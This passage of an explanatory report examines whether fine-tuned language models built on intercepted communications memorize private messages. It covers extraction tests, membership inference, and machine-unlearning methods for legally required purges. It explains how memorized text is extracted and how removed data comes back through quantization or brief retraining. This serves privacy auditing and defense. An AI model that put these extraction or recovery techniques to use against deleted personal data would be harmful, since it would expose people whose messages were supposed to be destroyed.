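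In practice a model would store much less than this. Morris and colleagues trained each model for a million steps on data with no general patterns to learn. In ordinary training, much of the capacity goes to grammar, facts and other patterns that many texts share. When the researchers used real text, models memorized individual examples until their capacity was full. With more data than that, the models memorized less of each example and learned more of the general patterns. A model that the NSA fine-tunes also starts with weights already full of what it learned in earlier training, and it needs that learning to be useful.

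The 3.6 GB figure is an estimate, not a proven limit. The largest model in the capacity experiment had 20 million parameters, so the estimate for an 8-billion-parameter model extrapolates by a factor of 400. The training method may also not find the best way to store data, so the true capacity could be higher. Other tests give lower numbers. For example, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for its own family of models when they had to memorize random labels.

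Adapters needed separate measurement because their weights affect the output only through a frozen model. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) repeated the random-token experiment with adapters. On a small model, they stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter, compared with 3.95 from training all the weights. Adapters of similar size stored about 50% more in the layers that process each token separately than in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

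| What stores the data | Bits per parameter | Resulting capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion-parameter model, random text | 3.6 | 3.6 GB |
| 8-billion-parameter model, random labels | About 0.8 | About 0.8 GB |
| 40-million-parameter adapter, using the full-model figure | 3.6 | 18 MB |
| 40-million-parameter adapter, using the adapter figures | 2.0 to 3.4 | 10 to 17 MB |

Tan and colleagues' own estimate is that an adapter of this size can store 10 MB. They call this a lower bound because the stored amount was still rising when their longest runs on ordinary language models ended.

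An adapter with 10 MB of capacity could hold only half a percent of the 2 GB of messages as raw text. But written language is repetitive, and a language model already encodes most of its patterns, so storing a message takes fewer bits than the raw text does. If the messages compressed to an eighth of their size, the adapter could hold about 4 percent of them.

That capacity is large enough to matter for a purge. The 400 messages from the wrongly targeted account come to about 0.8 MB before compression, so the adapter could hold all of them more than ten times over. If 10 MB were shared equally among a million messages, each would get 80 bits, enough for three random eight-digit numbers, one of which might be the bookkeeper's invoice number. A capacity limit therefore cannot show that any particular message is missing, even when it shows that the adapter does not hold everything.

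### Fine-tuning on private messages

Email is less likely than a famous novel to be copied across the web, but it still contains repeated text because people quote earlier messages when they reply. If the bookkeeper's email starts a thread with nine replies, her words may appear ten times in the training set. Software that removes only identical files would leave all ten copies.

Tan and colleagues measured the effect of such repetition. They fine-tuned an adapter on 2,000 prompts about invented personnel records, in three passes through the data. Among the records they planted secrets that the model could not infer from anything else, such as random eight-digit identifiers. Each identifier carries 26.4 bits of information. The last column below gives the chance of guessing an identifier in one try, calculated from the average amount stored.

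| Times the identifier appeared in the data | Bits stored, on average | Rough chance of producing it in one try |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 1 in 90 million |
| 1 | 4.5 | 1 in 4 million |
| 4 | 18.9 | 1 in 180 |
| 16 | 23.8 | 1 in 6 |

An invoice number that appeared in only one email would be fairly safe under these conditions. If a thread repeated it sixteen times, ten tries would have about an 84 percent chance of producing it. The experiment used a small model and artificial data, so the exact figures would not carry over to intercepts. Repetition would probably still increase memorization, as it did in earlier studies of web text.

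The type of training also mattered. The figures in the table come from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the text it is given. With reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it generates itself, the same adapter stored none of the secrets. The model almost never produced a secret by chance, so training had no correct answer to reward. An agency that wants a model to sort or translate messages might reduce memorization by using reinforcement learning. But this method did store answers the model already produced often, and it is less suitable for teaching a model the content of the messages.

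Using a smaller adapter may reduce memorization less than its lower capacity suggests. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares adapters with 5.6 million and 45.1 million parameters on a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters.

| Adapter | Personal items from the most probable answer | Personal items from 32 random answers |
|---|---|---|
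| 5.6 million parameters | 40, of which 17 distinct | 849, of which 165 distinct |
| 45.1 million parameters | 40, of which 23 distinct | 849, of which 199 distinct |

The larger adapter had eight times the capacity but leaked only slightly more distinct items. Taking more answers to each prompt raised the number of distinct items about ninefold or more. If the NSA tested a model by taking one answer to each prompt, it could miss most of what an analyst would see over months of use.

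Experiments on real correspondence often use the Enron emails, which a U.S. energy regulator released while investigating the company. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes a test close to the bookkeeper's case. The researchers trained adapters on Enron emails, repeating some messages more often than others. They then prompted each model with the text before a phone number and counted a success only if the model produced every digit correctly.

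One drawback of testing with the Enron emails is that many models were originally trained on them, so a correct answer after fine-tuning may come from that earlier training. Cooper and colleagues' study of near-exact copies examined the Pythia models, which were trained on these emails. It found that in larger Pythia models, more of the extraction risk for the emails came from the exact wording than in smaller ones, and less from close variants.

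Whether testers can extract one person's data from a model also depends on the other people's data in its training set. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), researchers fine-tuned models on encyclopedia text with Enron email addresses inserted. Each address appeared only once, and the researchers first checked that the original models could not produce it. Adding or removing some addresses changed which of the others they could extract.

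This creates a problem for purges. Suppose the NSA retrains its model without the 400 messages and finds that the bookkeeper's email, which it had lawfully kept, is now easier to extract. Nobody did anything wrong, but the earlier test of her email is out of date. An agency would have to repeat the test whenever the training data changed, not just run it once at the end of training.

Later training can have a similar effect even if it contains no private data. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can reawaken privacy risks in a language model. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports such an effect with the Enron emails. This is consistent with Tan and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning stored no planted secrets, since it may add few new secrets to a model but make those already in it easier to extract. The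 NSA could therefore test a model, find no leak, and give it to the CIA, whose further training on harmless material could make it output private text.

### Detecting that a message was in the training data

It may be possible to tell that a model was trained on an email even if the model does not reproduce a word of it. Methods for doing this are called membership inference. In the simplest version, a tester calculates the model's loss on a text and guesses that the text was in the training data if the loss is below a cutoff. This relies on the tendency of models to predict text they were trained on slightly better than similar text they were not.

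Morris and colleagues found that testing whether a text was in a model's training data was easier than extracting the text in every comparison they made. In some models the test scored 0.97, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect, although they could not extract any of the same texts. This matters under FISA, which defines a communication's contents to include its existence. An agency's model could pass every extraction test and still be used to show that a bookkeeper wrote to a freight agent. But whoever ran the test would need the bookkeeper's email or a good guess at its wording.

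Membership inference works much less well on models trained on very large datasets. Morris and colleagues derived a formula for how the score falls as the dataset grows, and its predictions were mostly close when they tested it on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The formula predicts that the simple test is no better than guessing once a model has trained on at least 100 tokens per parameter, which they say is true of current language models.

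Stronger tests do somewhat better. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues adapted a method that trains many comparison models to learn how a text's loss changes when the text is in the training data. They applied it to models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. The test worked, but in practical settings it would rank a random training text above a random unseen text less than 70 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance.

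These results are reassuring for a model trained on the email once among trillions of tokens, but less so for a fine-tuned model. Two gigabytes of messages contain roughly 500 million tokens, or about 0.06 tokens per parameter for a model with 8 billion parameters. That is more than a thousand times below the level at which the formula predicts that membership inference will fail. The formula does not directly apply, because Morris and colleagues developed it for models that start from random weights. But membership inference is usually expected to fail because there is too much training data for the size of the model, and that is not the case here.

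Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues also found that success at membership inference is not simply related to other measures of privacy. A low membership inference score therefore cannot replace an extraction test, and a model that passes an extraction test may still reveal whether a particular text was in its training data.

### Reproducing a record and inferring a fact

Most extraction tests compare wording, but minimization rules also protect facts. If a model's output revealed in different words that the bookkeeper's company had paid late, a test that allows five token edits would miss the disclosure.

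A correct answer also does not prove that the fact came from her email. The model might have learned it from the agent's complaint to someone else, or inferred it from a document that the analyst had just supplied. It might also have guessed, since late payment is a common subject of letters about invoices.

A model that guesses an email address correctly can easily appear to have leaked it from its training data. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) examines tests in which researchers give a model a cue, such as a name, and ask for the matching address. A model with 1.3 billion parameters produced 276 correct addresses, about 0.1 percent of all attempts. Gmail addresses made up 253 of the correct answers, which overlapped heavily with the cues. Anyone who knows a person is named Jane Smith can guess janesmith@gmail.com and will sometimes be right.

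Morris and colleagues deal with guessing by comparing the trained model with a reference model, which stands for what a good model would predict from general patterns. The information that counts as memorized is roughly

log₂ p(text | trained model) − log₂ p(text | reference model)

and it counts as zero if the result is negative. Suppose the reference model gives an email address a probability of 1 in 4 and the trained model 1 in 3. The difference is only 0.4 bits, so the trained model has learned almost nothing specific about that person. If the probability of the invoice number rises from 1 in 90 million to 1 in 6, the difference is nearly 24 bits, and guessing is not a plausible explanation.

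For the bookkeeper, the best comparison would be an otherwise identical model that the NSA trained without her email. Engineers could ask both models about the late payment in many different ways. If only the model trained on her email answers correctly, the fact probably came from that email. If the rules are read to cover "information," the agency would then have to remove the fact. If both models answer equally well, destroying her email was enough to meet that duty. Any remaining harm comes from letting analysts ask the question, and the rules on queries and sharing would have to address that harm.

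Training a second model for every email would cost too much, but an agency could train one for a group of messages, such as the 400 from the wrongly targeted account. However, most published tests look for text or for items with a fixed form, such as phone numbers, so an agency testing for facts would have less established practice to follow.

### Whether good design prevents reproduction

Feldman argues for lighter rules partly on the grounds that "a properly designed model cannot reproduce specific training records on demand." He considers the risk of memorization increasingly manageable. Besides the testing and filtering in his proposed safe harbor, developers can limit each record's effect during training and log what the model produces. He also cites a technique that reduced the measured leakage of personal information to zero.

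Several findings support him. Very little of most books can be extracted from most models. When Morris and colleagues trained models on enough text and carefully removed duplicates, the extraction rate for training text fell to nearly the same level as for text the models had never seen. The remaining successful extractions came from the models' general knowledge of language. A developer who removes repeated passages, makes few passes through the data and trains on a large, varied dataset can therefore expect little verbatim copying on average.

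However, the claim is wrong as a general statement unless "properly designed" means that the model does not memorize. Llama 3.1 70B, a capable model from a major developer, can reproduce a whole novel from a few opening words. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 had commercial safeguards and still produced most of the same book on request. The developers may not have tried hard enough to prevent this, but if so, an agency could not assume that ordinary good practice is enough.

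A measured rate of zero also depends on the test. Some passages of *The Great Gatsby* had zero chance of appearing word for word but a high chance of appearing with small changes. Longer prompts exposed most of *Beloved*, and repeated sampling exposed many more personal details than a single answer did. Most of Feldman's safeguards, such as filters and logs, do not change the weights.

The words "on demand" make the claim more plausible, because an analyst who asks for the bookkeeper's email will probably not get it. But ordinary work can give a model the opening words it needs to reproduce the email. Suppose the NSA has destroyed the email but is allowed to keep a later message in the thread that quotes only its first two lines. An analyst pastes that message into the model and asks it to complete the quotation. If the model has memorized the email, it may supply the rest, even though nobody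 intended to extract it.

The NSA could find out beforehand more easily than outside researchers because it has the weights and the complete training data. It could calculate p for every passage in the million messages, using prompts of several lengths. Testing for near copies would take about 20 times as much computation. The agency could then look at the highest figures instead of the average and see whether the bookkeeper's email was among them. But the test compares the model's predictions with the original text, so the agency would have to run it before destroying the email.

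## Experiments on removing data from a trained model

Suppose the NSA's tests show that its model can reproduce the Ohio bookkeeper's email, and the agency must remove it. Engineers can retrain the model without the email or adjust the finished weights until the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the email. Researchers call both methods "machine unlearning." Adjusting the weights usually takes less computation, but it often leaves the text recoverable or damages the rest of the model. For a fine-tuned model, retraining may take little enough computation that the agency does not need to adjust the weights instead.

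### What counts as removal

Researchers usually judge removal by comparing the resulting model with one that never trained on the email. Training involves chance, such as the order of the texts, so two runs on the same data end with slightly different weights. Researchers therefore compare how likely each possible result is after removal and after retraining without the email. In exact unlearning, these probabilities are identical. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) says this is rarely attainable for large models, so most researchers accept a near match, called approximate unlearning.

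Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give a common definition of a near match. Let R be any set of possible models, such as all those that complete the bookkeeper's invoice number. A removal method meets the definition if, for every such set,

P(removal gives a model in R) ≤ e^ε · P(retraining gives a model in R) + δ

and if the same holds with removal and retraining swapped. The number ε limits the proportional difference between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small extra difference. Suppose that 2 percent of retraining runs would give a model that completes the invoice number. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.000001, removal may give such a model at most 2.2 percent of the time. With ε = 3 the limit is 40 percent, so a guarantee with a large ε is worth little.

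Some methods come with a proof that they meet such a definition. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) uses "certified" to mean close to the retrained result, rather than able to pass a particular test. But *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) reports that most of the theory covers models with few variables and a simple, bowl-shaped loss. Language models have neither, so the evidence about them comes mainly from experiments.

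A model can meet the standard and still predict some of the deleted text. A model trained without the email might still complete "the invoice is" with "late," because many people write that. Triantafillou and colleagues define a memorization score as the probability of a correct answer with the example in training minus the probability without it. If the model completes an ordinary phrase 30 percent of the time either way, the score is zero. If training on the email raises the chance of producing the invoice number from 1 in 90 million to 1 in 6, the score is about 0.17.

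If the model has barely memorized a message and the message has little effect on other answers, leaving the weights alone gives nearly the same result as retraining without the message. Triantafillou and colleagues call the removal of particular examples "untraining" and want to reserve "unlearning" for the removal of a whole subject or behavior. A purge is untraining, because the NSA has to destroy certain messages but may keep what it lawfully learned about Karachi freight from other messages.

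This makes the list of deleted items important. If nine replies quote the bookkeeper's email and the agency removes only the original before retraining, the new model can learn her words from the replies. It could then reproduce the email even though it fully meets the mathematical standard.

### The cost of training again

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token of text. The estimates below assume chips that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second and a set of one million messages totaling 500 million tokens.

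| Training run | Operations | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model, three passes through the messages | 7.2 × 10¹⁹ | 6 hours on 8 chips |
| Fine-tune a 400-billion-parameter model, three passes | 3.6 × 10²¹ | 25 hours on 100 chips |
| Train a 400-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 104 days on 10,000 chips |

Real runs take longer because of interruptions and testing. Engineers must also repeat any training the agency did after fine-tuning, such as training the model to follow instructions. Still, training from scratch takes about 10,000 times as much computation as fine-tuning a model of the same size. Much of the research on approximate methods assumes that retraining takes too much computation, which is true of a frontier model but may not be true of a fine-tuned one. Gulati and Wunder (2026) likewise note in *Deletion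 You Can Check* that if retraining is practical for a particular request, the owner can simply use the retrained model.

Retraining requires the agency to still have the rest of the data. Suppose the NSA reads its duties narrowly and keeps using a model after most of its training messages have aged off. If it then learns that an account was wrongly targeted, it can no longer repeat the original run with only that account's messages removed. It would have to train a different model on whatever data it still holds.

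Even perfect retraining does not guarantee the privacy of everyone else in the data. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that for some tasks, any removal method that aims to match retraining lets an attacker who controls a few participants reconstruct almost all the training data. The tasks were specially chosen, so the result does not mean that an ordinary purge would expose a million messages.

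### How the cheaper methods change the weights

The simplest method is gradient ascent, which reverses the direction of an ordinary training step so that the loss on a text rises:

w(new) = w(old) + η · g(w(old))

Here g is the gradient for the deleted text alone. The update makes the email less probable from now on, but it does not restore the model that would have existed without the email. The loss has no upper limit, so engineers must decide when to stop. If they go on too long, the model loses its general ability to handle language.

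*Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) tried gradient ascent on particular passages. Before unlearning, one model recited a list of publishers' addresses. Afterwards, it ran publishers' names together into nonsense. The effect on other tasks depended on which text was removed. With the same amount of unlearning, average performance on those tasks fell by 0.4 percent for Enron emails and 4.5 percent for patent text.

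To limit the damage, engineers can combine gradient ascent on the deleted messages with ordinary training on messages they are keeping. The program then minimizes

L = −L(deleted) + L(kept)

Negative preference optimization shrinks the steps of gradient ascent as the text being removed becomes less probable. It adapts methods that train a chatbot on pairs of better and worse answers, but it uses only the worse answers, which here are the text to be removed. A simple version multiplies each gradient-ascent step by 2r/(1 + r), where r is the text's current probability divided by its probability before removal began. This multiplier starts at 1 and falls to about one-fiftieth once the text is a hundred times less probable.

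Both methods lower the probability of particular words, which raises the probability of others. Triantafillou and colleagues describe an experiment in which the probability shifted to paraphrases, so the model stopped producing the target text but still output the unwanted information in other words. In the bookkeeper's case, a model might stop reproducing her email but still output that her company paid late.

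Other methods work on a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it calculates between input and output. Representation misdirection changes the weights so that text about the deleted subject produces representations pointing in a random direction, while other text produces nearly the same representations as before. The model's answers about the deleted subject then become unreliable.

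Engineers may also try to change only the weights that matter most. In *FIT to Forget*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) switch off each layer in turn, measure how much the loss on the text to be deleted changes, and update only the quarter of the layers with the largest effect. They warn against editing a very small, fixed set of weights, because traces of the same information may remain elsewhere.

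Distillation is more drastic. Engineers first suppress the unwanted material with one of the methods above. They then train a second model, which starts from random weights, to copy the first model's output probabilities on other text. The second model learns the behavior reflected in those outputs but mostly does not acquire the suppressed material.

All of these methods require the text being removed, because the program has to calculate the model's loss on that text or its internal representations of it. An agency that promptly destroys the files can't use these methods afterward. Retraining needs only a record of which messages to leave out. If the messages came from a wrongly targeted account, running them through a training program would also be a further use of the data. The agency could answer that it is using the messages only to remove them from the model, but it wouldn't need to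 make that argument if it retrained without them.

### What the benchmarks remove

Two benchmarks from 2024, TOFU and MUSE, shaped much of the research. For TOFU, researchers fine-tune a model on facts about invented authors and then try to remove the facts about some of them. Because the authors do not exist, the model could not have learned these facts in earlier training. MUSE uses news articles and books. Its six criteria include whether the model still reproduces the text, whether it can still answer questions about it, whether anyone can tell that it was trained on the text, and whether it remains useful.

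| Benchmark | What researchers remove | Comparison with a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU | Invented authors and the facts about them | Yes, though some later users leave it out |
| MUSE | News and book text | For the test of whether the text was in training, but not for recitation or facts |
| RWKU | Knowledge about the real world, including personal information | No |
| WMDP | Hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity | No |

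Yoon and colleagues object that many researchers judge removal by counting how often the model fails to give the old answer. A model that refuses every question may score better on that measure than a properly retrained model, which sometimes guesses right.

Another problem is that minimization can require removing a single message while keeping related information. The NSA may have to remove one of the bookkeeper's emails and keep three others that it lawfully holds, along with everything else it knows about the freight agent. By contrast, *ICCU* (2026) points out that removing an author in TOFU means removing the name, birthplace, parents and books together. A method that erased the agent from the model would do well on a benchmark of this kind but make the model useless to the analysts following him. The 2022 work on gradient ascent targeted particular passages, but most benchmarks since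 then have not tested the removal of single messages.

### How removed material comes back

In 2024 researchers found two easy ways to recover material that had seemed to be removed from a model. One was quantization, which means storing the weights with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls it one of the easiest attacks because it needs no special prompts or access to the training data.

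Rounding explains much of the effect. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. Suppose the nearest available values for a weight are 0.40 and 0.50, and unlearning has moved it from 0.43 to 0.41. Both round to 0.40, so the change disappears. Methods designed to avoid damaging the model make small changes, which are the kind that rounding erases. An agency could erase these changes by accident if it compressed a model to run on a laptop in the field.

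The second way was brief further training. A few steps on the deleted material, or sometimes on harmless text about related or even unrelated subjects, brought back much of what a model had apparently lost. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) distinguishes unlearning that deletes information from every layer from unlearning that leaves it in the middle layers and only suppresses it at the output. Fast recovery suggests that the information was suppressed rather than deleted.

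In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed that a model's weights can keep traces of its training that its outputs don't show. They trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model until their outputs were almost identical. Judged by its outputs, the bilingual model had lost its Korean. But when both models were trained on Korean text, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and copied the same outputs, learned Korean at about the same speed as the English-only model, so the formerly bilingual model's advantage came from its old weights.

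Lee and colleagues also found a compromise that takes less computation, in which the second model starts from the suppressed model's weights mixed with random noise. More noise made the suppressed knowledge harder to recover but required more training to repair the damage. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained from scratch, with 60 to 80 percent of the computation. On a larger public model, Gemma-2-2B, the method lowered the score on a broad test of knowledge by 4.88 percent, perhaps because the researchers used little text for the repair.

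This is good evidence that real removal is possible after training, but it is of limited use to the NSA. Korean made up half of the training data in the main experiment, whereas the email is one message in a million. Distillation also has to rebuild the whole model, including everything it learned before it was trained on any intercepts. Repeating the fine-tuning run would normally take less compute and would meet a clearer standard.

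Newer methods resist recovery better. With *RepSelect* (2026), quantization and further training on harmless text raised the probability of the removed answers by at most 0.1 points. But those answers concerned hazardous biology, and fine-tuning on text about that subject was a stronger attack. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* kept recitation low after 4-bit quantization on both the news and book parts of MUSE.

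Quantization is still a problem. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) describes it as substantially weakening existing unlearning methods, and *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) found more leftover memorization at 4 bits than at 8. The choice of measure also matters. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compared 20 measures on 150 unlearned models, and several common ones, including measures of text overlap and extraction, gave many models different scores after quantization. An agency would have to test the version it runs and retest it after every compression or update.

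### Comparing the results with retraining

Gulati and Wunder's experiment from November 2026 is the closest to a purge of intercepts. They fine-tuned models with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on 1,000 records, then tried to remove 200 of those records. They also trained each model again without the 200, so they knew what a correct result looked like. In one part of the study, the records were scientific texts of around 200 tokens, about the length of the bookkeeper's email.

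To pass, an unlearned model had to meet several conditions at once:

- A membership test had to do no better than guessing, with a score between 0.45 and 0.55, at telling the deleted records from records the model had never trained on.
- The loss on the deleted records had to move at least half as far as it did with retraining, while the loss on the kept records moved by no more than a fifth of that amount.
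- The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, could rise by at most 10 percent on kept and on unseen records.

Gulati and Wunder tried gradient ascent and negative preference optimization, each combined with training on kept records, and SCRUB, which trains a copy of the model to match the original's predictions on kept records and diverge from them on deleted ones. On the scientific texts, no setting they tested passed. Some models would have passed on the membership test alone, but only because they were too damaged to predict any records well.

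The membership test failed on a second collection, of book passages. A retrained model should have scored about 0.5, because its fine-tuning had excluded the deleted passages, but one scored 0.257. The comparison passages differed from the deleted ones in ways unrelated to the deletion. When the researchers replaced them with unused passages from the same source, the score rose to 0.523. They made this correction after seeing the problem, and for only one model. The same problem could affect the NSA, which would need comparison messages of the same kind and period as the ones it removed. Otherwise it might reject a successful deletion or accept a failed one.

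The study tested a limited set of methods on small models, so it does not show that approximate removal always fails, but its findings are consistent with other results. *Hubble* (2025) describes tests of three removal methods on an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers had inserted known passages into its original training data. None of the methods reached the target, and all three also harmed the model's performance on passages it was supposed to keep.

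Averages can also hide failures on individual records. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) compared one general membership test for all records with tests tailored to each record. The tailored tests were much stronger and showed that earlier studies had overestimated the privacy that unlearning provided. Unlearning also made some of the remaining records easier to identify.

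Removal can also leave traces. If someone has copies of the model from before and after the removal, the records whose loss changed most are likely to be the deleted ones. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) adds that strange answers from the new model can show that something is missing. If the CIA kept an old copy of the NSA's model, comparing it with the updated one might help someone work out that the bookkeeper had written to the freight agent, a fact that FISA also protects. Proving to an outside inspector that a removal took place is a separate and harder task.

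### Many deletions in a row

An agency would have to purge data more than once. *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning* (2026) compared successive removals from one model with the same removals each made on a fresh copy. At the same level of forgetting, the successive removals damaged the model more, and the damage grew with each round. It was worse when the requests were similar, because each one lowered the probability of the same words again.

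The survey *SoK* (2025) reports that a model often loses well over 3 percent of its performance with each removal request. Even at 3 percent, twenty successive requests would leave 0.97²⁰, or 54 percent, of the original performance.

Xu and colleagues ran the longest test, with up to 300 successive requests on models of up to 14 billion parameters. They used 600 invented texts containing personal, copyrighted or harmful material, and compared each result with a model they had fine-tuned only on the texts it was supposed to keep. A score of 1 means that the unlearned model matched that reference model, and the score falls if it remembers too much or too little. These are the results for Llama 3 8B after 300 requests:

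| Method | Match on deleted texts | Match on kept texts | General knowledge test | Math test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 66.0% | 58.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 24.4% | 0.0% |
| Negative preference optimization, held close to a reference model | 0.59 | 0.60 | 61.2% | 53.0% |
| Adaptive localization | 0.60 | 0.62 | 62.2% | 57.1% |
| FIT, Xu and colleagues' method | 0.73 | 0.71 | 65.6% | 57.0% |

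Gradient ascent had already destroyed the model by the sixtieth request. The model scored 24.4 percent on the knowledge test, about what random guessing gives on four-choice questions. FIT did far better, and held up best after 4-bit rounding and after further training on a mixture of kept and unrelated text. But its match of 0.73 on the deleted texts was still far from the reference model. On the larger Qwen3 14B, the match rose to 0.89, but the math score was 74.3 percent, compared with 84.8 percent for the reference.

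FIT gets some of its stability by skipping passages that look redundant because they resemble earlier deletions. An extra test is meant to keep it from skipping sensitive details, but an agency required to destroy every listed message would find it hard to defend skipping any passages.

In October, *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) reported a method that chooses each unlearning update to interfere less with earlier ones. On TOFU and RWKU, the method kept more of the model's abilities than rival methods did, without weakening the forgetting. Neither benchmark tests the removal of individual messages, so the result doesn't show whether the method would solve the NSA's problem.

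Another approach is to handle requests in periodic batches, which reduces the number of updates. A monthly batch might meet the NSA's 30-day limit for destroying data from a wrongly targeted account, if the agency scheduled it carefully. It fits less well with the duty to destroy domestic messages "promptly."

### Filters and suppressed features

An agency could stop the model from showing the email without changing its weights. The simplest tool is an output filter, which checks each answer and blocks forbidden text. But the filter needs some record of the bookkeeper's invoice number to recognize it, so the agency might have to keep the information it was supposed to destroy. The agency could store just a mathematical fingerprint of the number, but the filter would then catch only exact matches, so it would miss a paraphrase.

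*Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction* (2026) has the model check and revise its own answers. In examples with a 27-billion-parameter model, the first draft revealed the information and later drafts left it out. Revision averaged about five rounds. When one question in ten involved forbidden material, the average response time rose from 1.1 to 3.7 seconds. The information stayed in the weights, and at the NSA the early drafts could also be logged.

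Feldman's case for a safe harbor relies partly on a technique that reduced measured leakage to zero. *PrivacyScalpel* (Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result. The researchers fine-tuned two models, Gemma2-2b and Llama2-7b, on the Enron emails and looked for the layer that best distinguished text with email addresses from text without them. They used a second, smaller network to break that layer's numbers down into 65,536 features, and picked out those most active around email addresses. As the model wrote an answer, they switched these features off or pushed them in the opposite direction.

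The test used 3,300 pairs of names and email addresses from Enron. Each pair had four fixed prompts, such as "The email address of [NAME] is", making 13,200 in all. Without any defense, Gemma2-2b gave the right address for 5.15 percent of the prompts, or about 680. With the defense at its best setting, it gave none and kept 99.4 percent of its average score on three question-answering tests.

The zero result applies only to email addresses and to those four prompts. Even if the 13,200 attempts were independent, finding no leaks would be compatible with a true leakage rate of up to about 1 in 4,400. The experiment did not cover phone numbers, invoice numbers, facts or whole messages. In one version of the method, leakage rose from zero to 2.52 percent when only 1 percent of the data was used to set it up.

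More important for a purge, the method does not change the model's weights, so it destroys no data, and anyone who has the weights can run the model without it. The method might help keep Americans' details out of answers, but it suppresses email addresses as a class, so it would probably also hide addresses that analysts are allowed to see and need for their work.

### Removal, suppression and the legal duty

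*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that people confuse three things: removing data from a model, suppressing it in the model's answers and complying with a law. A. Feder Cooper, who co-led the project, also co-wrote the essay on memorized works that the Munich court cited.

They argue that a filter does not remove the email from the weights, so it cannot satisfy a law that requires removal. But retraining without the email does not guarantee that the model will never reveal what was in it. If an analyst's question mentions the bookkeeper's employer, a retrained model might still infer the late payment from other people's messages. Neither method controls what the analyst does with the answer, and both can affect unrelated answers.

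Whether a method is enough depends on the law. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling in which the EU's highest court required Google to hide certain links in its search results from users in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. In other cases the complaint is that an organization should not have used the data at all, and hiding the data does not resolve that complaint. Bogen and colleagues recommend that judges and regulators decide what they want and then accept reasonable efforts, because they do not expect the technology to improve much soon.

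Yoon and colleagues agree that the term "unlearning" covers too much, but more constructively, they conclude that the goal is clear and testable if the term means only that a model should match one retrained without a specified set of data. Refusals, filters and edited facts would get their own names and tests. Triantafillou and colleagues likewise use a different comparison for each goal, either a model retrained without the particular records or one retrained without any example of the concept. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025) reports an exact form of deletion and measures the model's behavior separately.

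Deciding which data to remove is easier for the NSA than in the general case. Bogen and colleagues worry about where to draw the line, for example whether a person's request should cover a family photo with someone else in it. A purge list gives identifiers for the messages, so most of that decision is already made. Quoted replies and copies are still difficult, but engineers can search the training set for them.

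Their advice about reasonable efforts is harder to apply. The general duty to minimize retention leaves room for imperfect methods, but the duty to destroy domestic messages is stricter. An NSA lawyer could defend an imperfect filter as a way to limit the sharing of names, but it would be much harder to argue that the same filter satisfies the duty to destroy messages.

The forecast about the technology has proved partly correct. Removal methods now work better under long series of requests and attempts at recovery, and distillation can remove a capability rather than hide it. But the approximate methods that Gulati and Wunder tested against exact retraining failed, even on small models.

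### One domestic message and 400 from one account

In the first case, the bookkeeper's email is a single domestic message in a fine-tuning set of one million. If tests show that the model has not memorized it, destroying the file may be enough, because retraining without the email would barely change the model.

If the model can reproduce the email, engineers could try to remove it with gradient ascent. This would take seconds, and the Enron results suggest that the damage to other abilities might be small. But with only one message, engineers can't compare a group of deleted records with a group of unseen ones. To judge the result properly, they would have to train several models with and without the email, and they could then use one of the models trained without it instead.

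The 400 messages from a wrongly targeted account are closer to the published experiments, though they make up 0.04 percent of the training set and Gulati and Wunder removed 20 percent. The messages come from one person's correspondence, so they share names, places and habits of phrasing. Repeatedly lowering the probability of those words could make the model worse at handling other messages about the same trade, which the agency may keep.

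Retraining is the better choice here. The NSA can drop the 400 messages, search the rest of the set for copies and quotations of them, and repeat the fine-tuning run, which takes a day or two of computing. It can take the old model out of service during this work, which also meets the duty to limit the use of listed data. The short run leaves most of the 30 days after a final finding for testing the new model and replacing copies at other agencies. If the CIA has trained its copy further, it must repeat that training on the new version.

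None of this works for a large model that the agency trained from scratch with intercepts mixed into the data. Retraining would take 104 days on 10,000 chips, more than three times as long as the rules allow for destruction after a final finding. The NSA would have to withdraw the model, or keep using it and explain to the Justice Department why it had missed the deadline.

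## Training designs that make later deletion possible

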